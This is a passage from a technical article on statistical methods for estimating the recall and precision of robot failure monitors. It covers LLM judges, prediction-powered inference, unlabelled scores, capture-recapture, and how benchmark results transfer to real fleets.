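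This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers, with Se and Sp estimated from a hand-labelled sample. The paper shows that the correction stays unbiased when the mix of cases changes, if the judge's error rates stay the same.

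The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that performs no better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias from using error rates measured on unrepresentative cases grows in proportion to 1/J, and that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J². A balanced accuracy of 0.77 corresponds to a J of 0.54, and 0.60 corresponds to 0.20, so 1/J² is about seven times as large for the weaker judge.

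Rare failures make the correction fragile even with a good judge. If q is the failure rate in the group, m is the share of episodes that the judge flags, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled successes and failures, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a variance for the estimated failure rate of

[ m(1 − m)/G + (1 − q)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + q² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ ] / J².

When q is tiny, the third term is close to zero and the error in specificity matters most. In the fleet's silent episodes, the judge's sensitivity is 20%. If the operator measures its specificity as 90.5% instead of 90%, the correction gives over 460 misses instead of 20. If the operator measures 89.5%, the correction gives a negative number. Reducing the standard error of the specificity to half a percentage point takes about 3,600 hand-labelled successes.

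Even if both rates were known exactly, the estimated number of misses would still have some error. The number of false flags among the silent episodes varies by chance by about 29 from one log to another. Dividing by J turns this variation into an error of about 290 misses if the judge's sensitivity is 20%, or 44 if it is 76%.

The operator might only want to test whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts this limit into one on the share of cases that the judge flags. With a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 90%, a limit of 0.2% on the silent failure rate becomes a limit of 10.13% on the share flagged. The judge would flag 10.00% of cases even if there were no failures. The difference is less than half the chance variation, so the test could hardly distinguish a monitor with no misses from one with 20.

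### When the judge and the monitor miss the same failures

The correction also assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the episode failed. In the example, they also depend on whether the monitor raised an alarm, since the judge recognises 90% of the failures that the monitor caught but only 20% of those it missed.

An operator who measures one sensitivity over all failures will get 76%. With that figure, the correction gives

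- (121.5 − 57.5) / 0.66 = 97 failures among the alarmed episodes
- (944.5 − 942.5) / 0.66 = 3 failures among the silent episodes.

The total of 100 failures is right, but the estimated recall is 97% instead of 80%. Using the two separate sensitivities would give the right answer on average, but to measure the second one, the operator would need a sample of missed failures, which the judge was meant to find.

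Fiedler found a similar problem with judges that graded answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, the comparison could rank the better model below the worse one with high confidence. Using one judge sensitivity for both alarmed and silent episodes is the same mistake.

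Like the robot's own success check, a judge can miss the same failures as the monitor if both rely on the same camera. This can also happen if they use similar vision-language models, as when Sentinel's progress check and the judge both query GPT-4o. FailBench offers indirect evidence of such shared errors. For each pair of judges, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This overlap averaged 0.28, and they conclude that the judges mostly fail on different attempts. But two judges that are each wrong a quarter of the time would have an overlap of only 0.14 if their errors were independent. Gemini and Gemma have about that error rate and an overlap of 0.27, so when one is wrong, the other is wrong about 43% of the time instead of 25%. The study did not compare judges with runtime monitors, so the 20% sensitivity in the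 example is an assumption.

The judge's and monitor's blind spots can also differ in a way that makes recall look too low. In the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, judges mostly detected when the robot handled the wrong object and mostly missed failed grasps and slips. A monitor based on the policy's internal features may do the opposite, in which case the judge would recognise a larger share of the failures the monitor missed than of those it caught. Suppose the monitor catches 80 of 100 failures, and the judge recognises 60% of the caught failures and 90% of the missed ones. If the judge never labels a success as a failure, the apparent recall is 48/66, or 73%, while the true recall is 80%.

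Injection tests can reveal, before the operator relies on the judge, whether its sensitivity differs between failures that the monitor caught and failures that it missed. The evaluator runs the judge on injected failures of both kinds. If the judge recognises 45 of 50 caught failures and 10 of 50 missed ones, using a single sensitivity for both groups is clearly wrong. These rates may still not hold for natural failures. A judge that uses evidence the monitor doesn't, such as a second camera or the weight of the packed box, is less likely to repeat the monitor's mistakes.

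### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids any assumption about which episodes the judge gets wrong. The judge labels everything, and a random human audit measures how far its total is off. For each silent episode i, write Yᵢ = 1 if it truly failed and 0 if not, and write Ŷᵢ for the judge's label. Adding and subtracting the judge's labels gives

Σ Yᵢ = Σ Ŷᵢ + Σ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ).

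The left side is the number of misses. The operator knows the first sum on the right, because the judge has labelled all S silent episodes. The second sum is the judge's total error, which a random audit of n episodes can estimate:

estimated misses = Σ Ŷᵢ over all silent episodes + (S/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) over the audited ones.

The judge's error on a random sample equals its overall error on average, whatever causes the error. The corrected estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge and the monitor miss exactly the same failures.

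Suppose that the judge flags 945 silent episodes as failures. Reviewers label a random sample of 1,225 silent episodes and find 3 failures, while the judge had flagged 123 in the same sample. The judge therefore overcounted by 120 in the sample, which scales up to 923 across all silent episodes. That leaves 945 − 923 = 22 misses. Since the monitor caught 80 failures, its recall is 80/102, or 78%.

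The audit alone would have given an estimate of 23 misses with a standard error of 12, compared with about 76 for the PPI estimate. If the judge had flagged ten more successes in the audited sample, which is quite likely by chance, the PPI estimate would have been −55 misses. The variance of PPI depends on how much Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ varies, and a judge with hundreds of false flags makes that difference vary far more than Yᵢ does. On these episodes, plain PPI would have a smaller standard error than hand labels alone only if the judge flagged fewer than about one success in 2,400.

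A tuned version gives the judge less weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

estimated failure rate = average Y in the audit + λ × (average Ŷ outside the audit − average Ŷ in the audit).

If the judge flagged an unusually small share of the audited episodes, the audit probably contains too few failures, and the second term adjusts for that. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's labels from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the true ones. For the fleet's silent episodes it is about 0.002, so tuned PPI gives this judge's labels almost no weight. Chen and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no labels and large samples, no well-behaved estimator in this setting has a lower variance than tuned PPI.

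### Why rare failures leave little to save

When machine labels far outnumber hand labels, tuned PPI multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. It therefore reduces the number of hand labels needed by at most a fraction ρ². The table gives this maximum for three judges, assuming that each is equally good on caught and missed failures.

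| Failure rate | Sensitivity 76%, specificity 90% | Both 77% | Both 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 4% |
| 10% | 28% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The second and third judges have the balanced accuracy of the best FailBench judge overall and on assembly, respectively. Savings shrink down each column because almost every flag is false when failures are rare, so a flag carries little information about the outcome. They shrink across each row because a weaker judge's flags match the true outcomes less closely. The failure rate in the last row is close to that of the fleet's silent episodes, about 0.2% of which failed. If the first judge's sensitivity on those episodes is only 20%, as in the example, the saving falls from 1% to 0.02%. A judge with 76% sensitivity would save half the labels there only if it flagged no more than about one success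 in 1,200.

A judge is much more useful on the alarmed episodes, where 14% failed. If the fleet ran in shadow mode and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the failures and 90% of the successes among these episodes, tuned PPI with 129 hand labels estimates precision about as well as 200 hand labels alone. A judge can also reduce the number of hand labels needed for laboratory test sets in which about half of the runs fail.

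### Fewer labels but more sessions

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, report a much larger saving on a different problem, deciding when a developer can stop testing. They tested coding agents, which write and change software. Their method keeps an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. Testing stops when the limit falls below a target, here 10%.

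They compared perfect labels with two ways of using a cheaper judge that agreed with the reference labels on 81.56% of sessions. The first, PPI, audited a random 10% of sessions. The second, PAC labelling, also audited every session where the judge's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The averages over 1,000 simulated trials were as follows.

| Method | Reference labels | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels throughout | 3,045 | 3,045 |
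| PPI | 896 | 8,943 |
| PAC labelling | 3,297 | 6,291 |

PPI saved 71% of the labels but needed almost three times as many sessions. PAC labelling needed more labels and more sessions than using perfect labels did. Li and colleagues used simple versions of the two methods and expect that tuning would improve them.

The saving would not carry over to estimating a fleet's recall. About 15% of the coding sessions contained a failure, compared with 0.2% of the fleet's silent episodes. Extra coding sessions also reveal more kinds of failure, which lowers the chance that the method is meant to limit, whereas running more episodes does not raise a monitor's recall. A stronger model, rather than people, also produced the reference labels in this experiment, so the 81.56% agreement is between two models.

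### Using simulated trials in place of a judge

The automatic labels in PPI can also come from a simulator instead of a judge. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) uses simulated trials to estimate how well a policy performs on a real robot. Its method, SureSim, pairs each real trial with simulated trials that have a matching object, starting position and random seed. The average difference within pairs measures the simulator's bias, and hundreds of further simulated trials provide the automatic labels.

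The experiment tested two policies on pick-and-place tasks, with 60 paired trials and a score from 0 to 1 that gave partial credit. To reduce noise, the simulated score was averaged over 20 slightly different positions for each real position.

| Test | Correlation, real and simulated | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
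| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

SureSim saves trials only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. In the last test, π0's real scores averaged 0.98, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulator's errors added more variation than its predictions removed. A fleet that succeeds in 99% of its episodes has much the same problem, however many simulations the operator runs. In the other two tests, adding simulations eventually stopped helping because the 60 pairs limited how well Badithela and colleagues could measure the simulator's bias.

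An evaluator could use the same pairing to estimate a monitor's recall on one class of failure. For each of 60 real drops, the evaluator would recreate the scene in simulation, make the robot drop the object, and record whether the monitor raised an alarm in the real and simulated versions. Thousands of further simulated drops would provide the automatic labels. The rarity of failures is less of an obstacle here because every episode is a failure, and if the monitor raised an alarm on 80% of them, the results would still vary enough for simulation to help predict them. However, the 60 real drops must be a random sample of all drops, including those that raised no alarm, and the operator still needs a human audit to find the drops the monitor missed.

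## Estimating recall from unlabelled scores and several monitors

Labelling recordings is slow, but a fleet can produce a failure score for every episode with little extra effort, and some fleets run several monitors at once. Several methods estimate recall from this unlabelled data, each by adding an assumption about how scores or alarms relate to real failures. Unlike prediction-powered inference, they include no random audit to correct the estimate when the assumption is wrong. The published tests described here used photographs, medical scans, text and customer records, not robots.

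### Two fleets with identical scores

Suppose two fleets have the same score for every episode, and reviewers have confirmed the same 80 failures among the alarms. The second fleet receives more instructions to do something other than the usual task, and its robots often do the usual task anyway, smoothly and with low failure scores.

| Score | Episodes | Failures in fleet 1 | Failures in fleet 2 |
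|---|---|---|---|
| Above the alarm threshold | 575 | 80 | 80 |
| Just below it | 925 | 15 | 15 |
| Low | 8,500 | 5 | 65 |

Recall is 80% in the first fleet and 50% in the second, but their scores are identical. The scores show how many episodes are in each row, but recall also depends on how often those episodes fail. Recall is therefore not identifiable from such data, meaning that different values of recall fit the data equally well, and collecting more unlabelled episodes doesn't help.

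Old labels help only with an assumption about what has changed since reviewers made them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves this for a classifier's accuracy, and shows that the same data can imply different error rates under different assumptions. For example, suppose an audit finds the example fleet's usual rates, and a month later the number of alarms doubles to 1,150 in 10,000 episodes. There are at least two explanations:

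- More episodes look risky, but episodes with an alarm fail as often as before, and so do silent ones. The monitor then catches 160 failures and misses about 19, for a recall of 89%.
- Failures have become more common, but the monitor still catches 80% of them and still raises alarms on 5% of successes. There are then about 867 failures, and the monitor misses 173.

### Adding up predicted probabilities

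If each episode had a trustworthy probability of failure p̂, the operator could estimate the counts by addition:

caught failures = Σ p̂ᵢ over alarmed episodes

missed failures = Σ p̂ᵢ over silent episodes

recall = caught / (caught + missed).

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives these sums, which the open-source library NannyML uses to estimate a classifier's performance without labels. In the first fleet, the average probabilities should be about 13.9% for alarmed episodes, 1.6% for those just below the threshold and 0.06% for the rest, which makes the sums 80 caught and 20 missed.

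The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 200 of every 1,000 episodes with a predicted probability of 20% fail. A monitor's raw score may not be a probability. Sentinel's action check, for instance, produces a running total of distances. An evaluator has to use labelled episodes to convert such scores into probabilities, and low scores are the hardest to convert because failures among them are rare. At a failure rate of 0.06%, 1,700 labelled episodes contain one failure on average.

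Even perfectly calibrated probabilities leave recall uncertain, because an episode with a 20% chance of failure either fails or doesn't. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) therefore draws each missing label at random using the predicted probability, which gives a distribution for recall instead of a single number. For the first fleet, 95% of that distribution would lie between roughly 72 and 88%. The second fleet has the same predicted probabilities and would get the same range, although its recall is 50%. Its low-scoring episodes fail 0.76% of the time instead of the predicted 0.06%, and the range doesn't account for errors in the predicted probabilities.

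Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, applied the idea to classifiers that label chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. A small added model reads the classifier's internal values and predicts the chance that each verdict is wrong. Averaging these chances over the "safe" verdicts estimates the fraction that are misses, as long as the added model is calibrated to current traffic. On test data like its training data, its probabilities were off by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on average. An error of 1.1 points in one direction across the fleet's 9,425 silent episodes would amount to about 104 misses, five times the real number. The error might be smaller for a robot that rarely fails, but it would have to be much smaller for the estimate to be useful.

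Sandoval and Topcu also used these estimates to detect changes in traffic. They gradually added a new category of harmful content, and their system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new content made up 11.5% of the traffic. The extra failures in the second fleet affect only 0.6% of episodes and leave the scores unchanged, so an alarm based on the scores could not detect them.

### How accurate the estimates are

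The most thorough recent test covers MOVAL, a tool that Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues built for image models and describe in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). Ordinary calibration adjusts all predictions together until the average confidence matches overall accuracy. When one class is rare, that average can be right even if the probabilities for the rare class are badly wrong. MOVAL instead calibrates each predicted class separately and averages several measures of confidence.

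The classification tests covered 197 changes in conditions. Most were artificial corruptions of ordinary photographs, and seven were sets of skin images from other sources. The average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

An error of 16 points would put the example fleet's estimated recall at 64% or 96%. The results varied by task. On one set of photographs with ten classes, MOVAL's average error for recall was 9.5 points. Estimates of accuracy have much smaller errors, but accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when failures are rare.

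Li and colleagues state that performance "is not identifiable in general" from unlabelled data without assumptions that link the old conditions to the new. They found that MOVAL's calibration remained informative when a scanner or imaging site changed but the relation between image and diagnosis stayed much the same. For a robot, the closest equivalent is probably a new camera filming the same work. They advise against relying on MOVAL when the population or the labelling rules change. For a robot, the population would change if its warehouse started to stock new products, and the labelling rules would change if slips started to count as failures. MOVAL tolerates some change in how common each class is, but its precision estimates are unreliable when the class of interest is extremely rare. In such cases, they recommend checking a modest labelled sample.

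Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) report in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* that confidence-based methods tend to overestimate accuracy when conditions change naturally, because models stay confident on unfamiliar inputs. To correct for this, they count an input as an error if the model's internal features for it are too far from those of the training data. The cutoff is the distance that 1% of ordinary inputs exceed. Across 13 image tasks, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 27% compared with the best existing method.

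The same rule would not work for a fleet with rare failures. Even if nothing had changed, it would count about 94 silent episodes as misses, when the true number is 20.

### Reweighting for changed conditions

Sometimes the operator knows what has changed. If an earlier audit covered the same conditions in different proportions, reweighting its labels can update the recall. Each labelled episode gets the weight

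w = share of its condition now / share of its condition in the audit,

and the estimate is the total weight of the caught failures divided by the total weight of all failures.

Suppose that 20% of the audited episodes took place in dim light. The monitor caught 12 of 20 failures in dim light and 68 of 80 in daylight. If 60% of episodes now take place in dim light, its weight is 3 and that of daylight is 0.5. The estimated recall is

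(3 × 12 + 0.5 × 68) / (3 × 20 + 0.5 × 80) = 70/100 = 70%.

This assumes that the failure rate and the monitor's recall within each condition have not changed. It also needs labelled failures from every condition that matters, including failures the monitor missed.

The same change in the data can have different causes, and reweighting is right for only some of them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one test, more users were actually inactive. In another, a simulated database fault recorded half the users as inactive. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

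| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting was very accurate when behaviour changed, but worse than doing nothing when the database had lost records. It treated active users with missing records like inactive users, who are more likely to cancel. A greasy camera lens could cause the same problem on a robot. Grease makes images look dim even in good light, so reweighting would give more weight to episodes in dim light, although the monitor may respond quite differently to grease.

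### Fitting two curves to the scores

Another approach assumes that the scores of failures and successes each follow a simple curve. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, call their method Semisupervised Performance Evaluation. If π is the failure prevalence, p₁ the curve for failures and p₀ the curve for successes, the distribution of all scores is

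p(s) = π p₁(s) + (1 − π) p₀(s).

The method looks for the prevalence and curves that best explain the unlabelled scores and a few labelled ones. An unlabelled score may come from either curve, while a labelled score counts only towards its own. The recall R at threshold τ is then the area under the failure curve above τ:

R(τ) = ∫ p₁(s) ds, from τ to infinity.

The false-alarm rate is the corresponding area under the success curve, and precision follows from recall, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence. The method repeats the calculation for many plausible pairs of curves to obtain an interval.

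Welinder and colleagues tested the method on pedestrian detectors and on classifiers of digits and satellite images, using 800 to 2,000 items each. With 20 labels, it was almost always more accurate than an estimate from the labels alone. Truncated normal and gamma distributions fitted most of the scores well. For one digit classifier, the scores did not fit the assumed distributions and the estimate was biased.

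A fleet with rare failures is a harder case. Twenty random labels from the example fleet would include no failure about four times out of five, so they would provide almost no information about the failure curve. Welinder and colleagues report difficulties with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 items that contain only 10 to 100 positives, and the example fleet has 100 failures in 10,000 episodes.

Labelling all the alarms shows the shape of the failure curve above the threshold, but the misses are below it, where the fleet has 470 successes for every failure. The scores barely constrain the curve there, so the estimate depends on the curve family the evaluator chose. If some failures score like successes, as in the second fleet, the method may attribute them to the success curve and overestimate recall.

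### Comparing two monitors

Capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of animal populations, does not use scores. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

Monitors can take the place of the two catches. Suppose that monitor A catches 80 failures, monitor B catches 50, and 45 of these are the same. Of the 50 failures that B caught, A caught 45, so A's estimated recall is 90%. The estimated total is

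80 × 50 / 45 = 89 failures.

There are actually 100 failures, and A's recall is 80%. The method assumes that A is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not B caught it. Here, A caught 45 of the 50 failures that B caught but only 35 of the 50 that B missed. If the monitors were independent, they would catch 40 of the same failures instead of 45, and the estimate would be correct.

Failures that neither monitor can detect are one possible cause. If 11 of the 100 failures are of this kind, and the monitors' detections are independent among the other 89, both monitors will catch the same 80 × 50 / 89 ≈ 45 failures on average, as in the example. The estimate of 89 then counts only the failures that the monitors can detect.

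More data narrows the interval without removing the bias. With 45 out of 50, the 95% interval for A's recall is 79 to 96%, which just includes the true value. With 450 out of 500, it is 87 to 92%, which excludes it. The method can also underestimate recall. If two monitors specialise in different kinds of failure and share only 35 catches, it estimates 114 failures and a recall of 70%.

The example also assumes that reviewers have confirmed every true alarm and removed the false ones. Suppose instead that each monitor raises false alarms on 5% of successes, independently of the other, and that these stay in the counts. A then has 575 alarms and B has 545, with about 70 in common. Applying the formula to these raw counts gives about 4,500 failures.

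As with a judge and a monitor, two monitors are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence, such as a camera and a scale. Injection tests can reveal dependence between them, but independence on injected faults doesn't guarantee independence on natural failures.

### Three or more monitors without confirmed alarms

With at least three monitors, a latent-class model can estimate recall without anyone confirming the alarms. It assumes that each episode belongs to one of two hidden classes, failure or success, and that the monitors raise alarms independently within each class. Write rⱼ and fⱼ for the recall and false-alarm rate of monitor j, and p for the failure prevalence. The probability that all three monitors raise an alarm is

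p × r₁r₂r₃ + (1 − p) × f₁f₂f₃,

and the other combinations have similar formulas. The software finds the rates that best match how often each combination occurs.

Two monitors are too few to estimate recall this way. They produce four combinations of outputs, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data give only three independent numbers for five unknown rates. Three monitors give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Four monitors give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the evaluator can use the extra six to detect a poor fit. The evaluator must also assume that the monitors do better than chance, because otherwise the model doesn't determine which class is failure.

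The model's hidden class corresponds to whatever makes the monitors raise alarms together, which may not be failure. If glare from a window sets off all three camera monitors in 200 successful episodes, and only 100 episodes fail, the hidden class may match the glare episodes better than the failed ones. The monitors' independence within each class therefore matters as much here as in capture-recapture, and it must now hold for false alarms too.

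Agreement alone is even less informative about recall. Roschewitz and Glocker describe a method that trains two copies of a model from different random starting points and uses their agreement rate to estimate accuracy. Two copies of a monitor that never raise an alarm would agree on every episode but have zero recall.

An evaluator who does not want to assume independence can report a range. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) does this for classifiers whose developers have only crude automatic labels. The developers may know what share of items the classifier flags and what share are truly positive, but not how many items are both. If we know only that 5.75% of the fleet's episodes have alarms and 1% fail, recall could be anywhere from 0 to 100% and precision could be up to 17%. The paper uses the crude labels to estimate bounds, but the range would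 be useful only if the labels were highly informative about which episodes failed.

### From flag rate to failure rate

If the operator already knows a monitor's precision and recall, a count of its alarms gives the number of failures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use this step to estimate how often users get a chatbot to break its safety rules. Such events are too rare to count directly, so SCARCE simulates them in stages. It keeps the 10% of samples with the highest risk scores, generates more samples like them and repeats. This gives the probability of a score above the threshold, the flag rate, which SCARCE converts into a failure rate:

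failure rate = flag rate × precision / recall.

Flag rate × precision and failure rate × recall both equal the share of cases that are flagged failures, so the formula is exact when all the figures describe the same population. For the example fleet, it gives a failure rate of 5.75% × 0.139 / 0.80 = 1%. The formula can't estimate recall, because it needs recall as an input.

Using precision and recall from an earlier population assumes that they stay the same in the new one. Wang and colleagues measured them on one style of attack and applied them to another. The score and the method for setting its threshold carried over, but precision and recall did not. In the main test, the estimated failure rate was only 58 to 62% of the target, compared with 103 to 104% when precision and recall were measured on the new attacks.

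Wang and colleagues expect precision and recall to stay constant when ordinary cases score far below the threshold, so that few of them cause false alarms. The example fleet does not meet this condition, since six in every seven of its alarms are false. When its alarms double to 1,150, the formula gives 200 failures, while the two explanations considered earlier gave 179 and 867. If failures have risen to 867 while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision has risen from 14% to 60%, and the formula's estimate is less than a quarter of the true number.

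### Testing an assumption with a small audit

The operator can test such an assumption with a small audit before relying on it. The operator writes down the method's predictions, draws recordings at random and has reviewers label them without seeing the scores. Which recordings are most useful to label depends on the method.

| Method | Prediction to check | Episodes to label |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Number of failures at each score level | Silent episodes, including low scores |
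| Reweighting | Failure rate and recall within each condition | Conditions that have become more common |
| Score curves | Number of failures below the threshold | Silent episodes, including low scores |
| Two or more monitors | Number of failures that no monitor caught | Episodes with no alarm from any monitor |
| Flag rate | Precision, then recall | Current alarms, then silent episodes |

Checking precision takes few labels. After the number of alarms doubles, labelling 100 of them should reveal about 14 failures if precision is unchanged and about 60 if failures have become more common, so one afternoon of reviewing would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

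Checking the predicted number of misses takes more work. Suppose calibrated probabilities predict 20 misses among the 9,425 silent episodes. A random sample of 1,225 should then contain between two and three misses on average. The operator could decide in advance to reject the prediction if reviewers find six or more, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the prediction were correct. If there are really 80 misses, as in the second fleet, the operator will reject the prediction about 95% of the time. With only 300 labels and a threshold of three or more misses, the operator will reject it slightly less than half the time.

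Smaller errors in the estimate are harder to detect. In the example with two monitors, capture-recapture predicts four failures that neither monitor caught, but there are actually 15. If about 8,950 episodes have no alarm from either monitor, a random sample of 1,225 of them would contain about two of the 15. An audit that rejects the prediction upon finding at least three failures would detect the error only about a third of the time.

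## How well benchmark detection rates predict field performance

A monitor's performance in the field can differ from its benchmark performance for several reasons, some of them harmless, although operators most often assume the two will match. For example, precision falls when failures become rarer, even if the monitor works exactly as before. Operators can tell which causes need fixing by measuring each one separately.

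### Splitting the gap into parts

Precision itself is awkward to split, because the drop that each cause seems to produce depends on the order in which the operator considers them. The number of true alarms per false alarm is easier to work with, because its causes multiply. With prevalence p, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

true alarms per false alarm = [p / (1 − p)] × (r / f).

On a benchmark where half of the runs fail, p/(1 − p) is 1, and the example fleet's monitor raises 16 true alarms for every false one. At the fleet's prevalence of 1%, the ratio of true to false alarms is 0.16. These ratios correspond to the precisions of 94% and 14% in the first section. If the false-alarm rate also rises from 5% to 26.5%, the ratio drops to 0.03 and precision to 3%. The lower prevalence cuts the ratio by a factor of 99 and the extra false alarms cut it by a factor of 5.3, regardless of which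 change is applied first.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured the 26.5% in simulation, so false-alarm rates can go wrong even without a move from simulator to robot.

The whole gap has five parts.

| Part of the gap | What it changes | How to measure it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prevalence | Precision | Put the field's failure rate into the formula |
| Mix of episodes | Recall and false-alarm rate | Reweight the benchmark's classes of failure and success |
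| Threshold transfer | Recall and false-alarm rate | Reset the threshold on successful field episodes |
| Sensing and physics | How well scores separate failures from successes | Compare AUROC on matched real and simulated runs |
| Definitions | All the rates | Label the same recordings under both definitions |

The first comparison is between the benchmark's definition of failure and the fleet's, because the other four comparisons mean little if only the benchmark counts a corrected slip as a failure.

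Field performance depends on the mix of successes as well as the mix of failures. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 2% of quick successes and 32% of slow, hesitant ones. If 10% of successes are slow in the benchmark and 40% are slow in the field, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14% with the same monitor and threshold. An operator can predict this rise by reweighting the two kinds of success, as with the classes of failure.

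### When the threshold does not carry over

A higher false-alarm rate in the field can have two causes, which need different remedies. One is a uniform shift in the monitor's scores. Suppose the scores for successes and failures are normally distributed with equal variance, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% on the benchmark. In the field, dim light raises every score by the same amount, so the false-alarm rate rises to 26.5% and recall rises to 97%. Raising the threshold by that same amount restores both original rates.

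If the dim light raises only the scores of successes, recall stays at 80% at the original threshold, but the monitor becomes worse at telling failures from successes. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% then cuts recall to 43%. AUROC also falls to 0.85, whereas it would stay at 0.96 if all the scores rose equally. An operator can reset the threshold using successful episodes alone, but needs labelled failures to measure the resulting recall.

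Xu and colleagues tested how much the thresholds of their method, FAIL-Detect, depend on conditions. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through each run, as if somebody had bumped it. One policy's success rate fell from 85% to 63% on a task where two arms pass a hammer, and from 77% to 53% on a frame-assembly task. Thresholds from undisturbed runs still worked well.

On real robots, some monitors with thresholds set from ordinary runs flagged nearly every successful run when the towel was crumpled or a new colour. Thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, so at least part of the problem was that the original thresholds didn't transfer.

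The difference in how well thresholds held up in simulation and on robots can't be attributed to the setting alone, because a bumped camera and a crumpled towel are different changes and the amount of calibration data also differed. Xu and colleagues set the width of the threshold band using 523 to 693 successes per task for the simulated policy above, but only 12 to 23 on the robots. A 5% bound needs at least 19. With so few runs, several target rates can produce the same threshold, and changing the target had less effect on the robots than in simulation.

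Xu and colleagues also report that successes in the changed conditions were often slow or jittery, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. Many of the false alarms would then be correct. The operator should decide whether such successes count as failures based on what the job requires, because an evaluator can make almost any monitor look better by reclassifying the successes it flags.

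Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots when the best of several scores was used for each test. An operator has to choose a score before knowing which will do best, so the small difference between these averages doesn't show how well the chosen score will transfer.

### Training and calibrating on changed conditions

One remedy is to collect runs under changed conditions before deployment. *SAFECAST* tests this on the SAFE monitor by adding distracting objects to the scene, or rewording the instruction without changing the task, and then running the policy again. It uses the new runs to train the monitor, set its threshold, or both.

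The simulated experiments used ordinary and altered runs from LIBERO and tested the monitors on LIBERO-Plus. In the real tests, a robot arm faced clutter, new objects, new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives the average F1 score over nine target false-alarm rates from 10 to 90%. The failure rates can be calculated from the F1 score of a monitor that always raises an alarm.

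| Policy and setting | Runs that failed | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 36% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 71% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 58% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 62% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The extra runs helped in all four settings. However, for π0 on the real robot, raising an alarm on every run would get a higher F1 than either monitor, partly because constant alarms get a high F1 when most runs fail. On the example fleet, constant alarms would have an F1 of 0.02.

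Few operators would accept a false-alarm target above 10%, so the results at 5% are more useful than the averages. For π0 at the 5% target, SAFE had an F1 of 0.85 in simulation and 0.15 on the robot. Given the failure rates, these figures imply a recall of at least 73% in simulation and about 8 to 14% on the robot. With the altered runs, SAFE's F1 on the robot rose to 0.24, which implies a recall of about 14 to 24%.

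This large drop is alarming, but it reflects more than the gap between simulation and reality. The robot ran a different version of π0, which the researchers had to fine-tune on 20 demonstrations because the original failed every preliminary run. They trained SAFE on 452 runs in simulation and 44 on the robot, and set its threshold using 45 successful runs in simulation and 14 on the robot. The tasks and the changes in conditions also differed. Still, the result shows that a monitor can score well on LIBERO-Plus and still have too little recall to be useful on a real robot with little training data.

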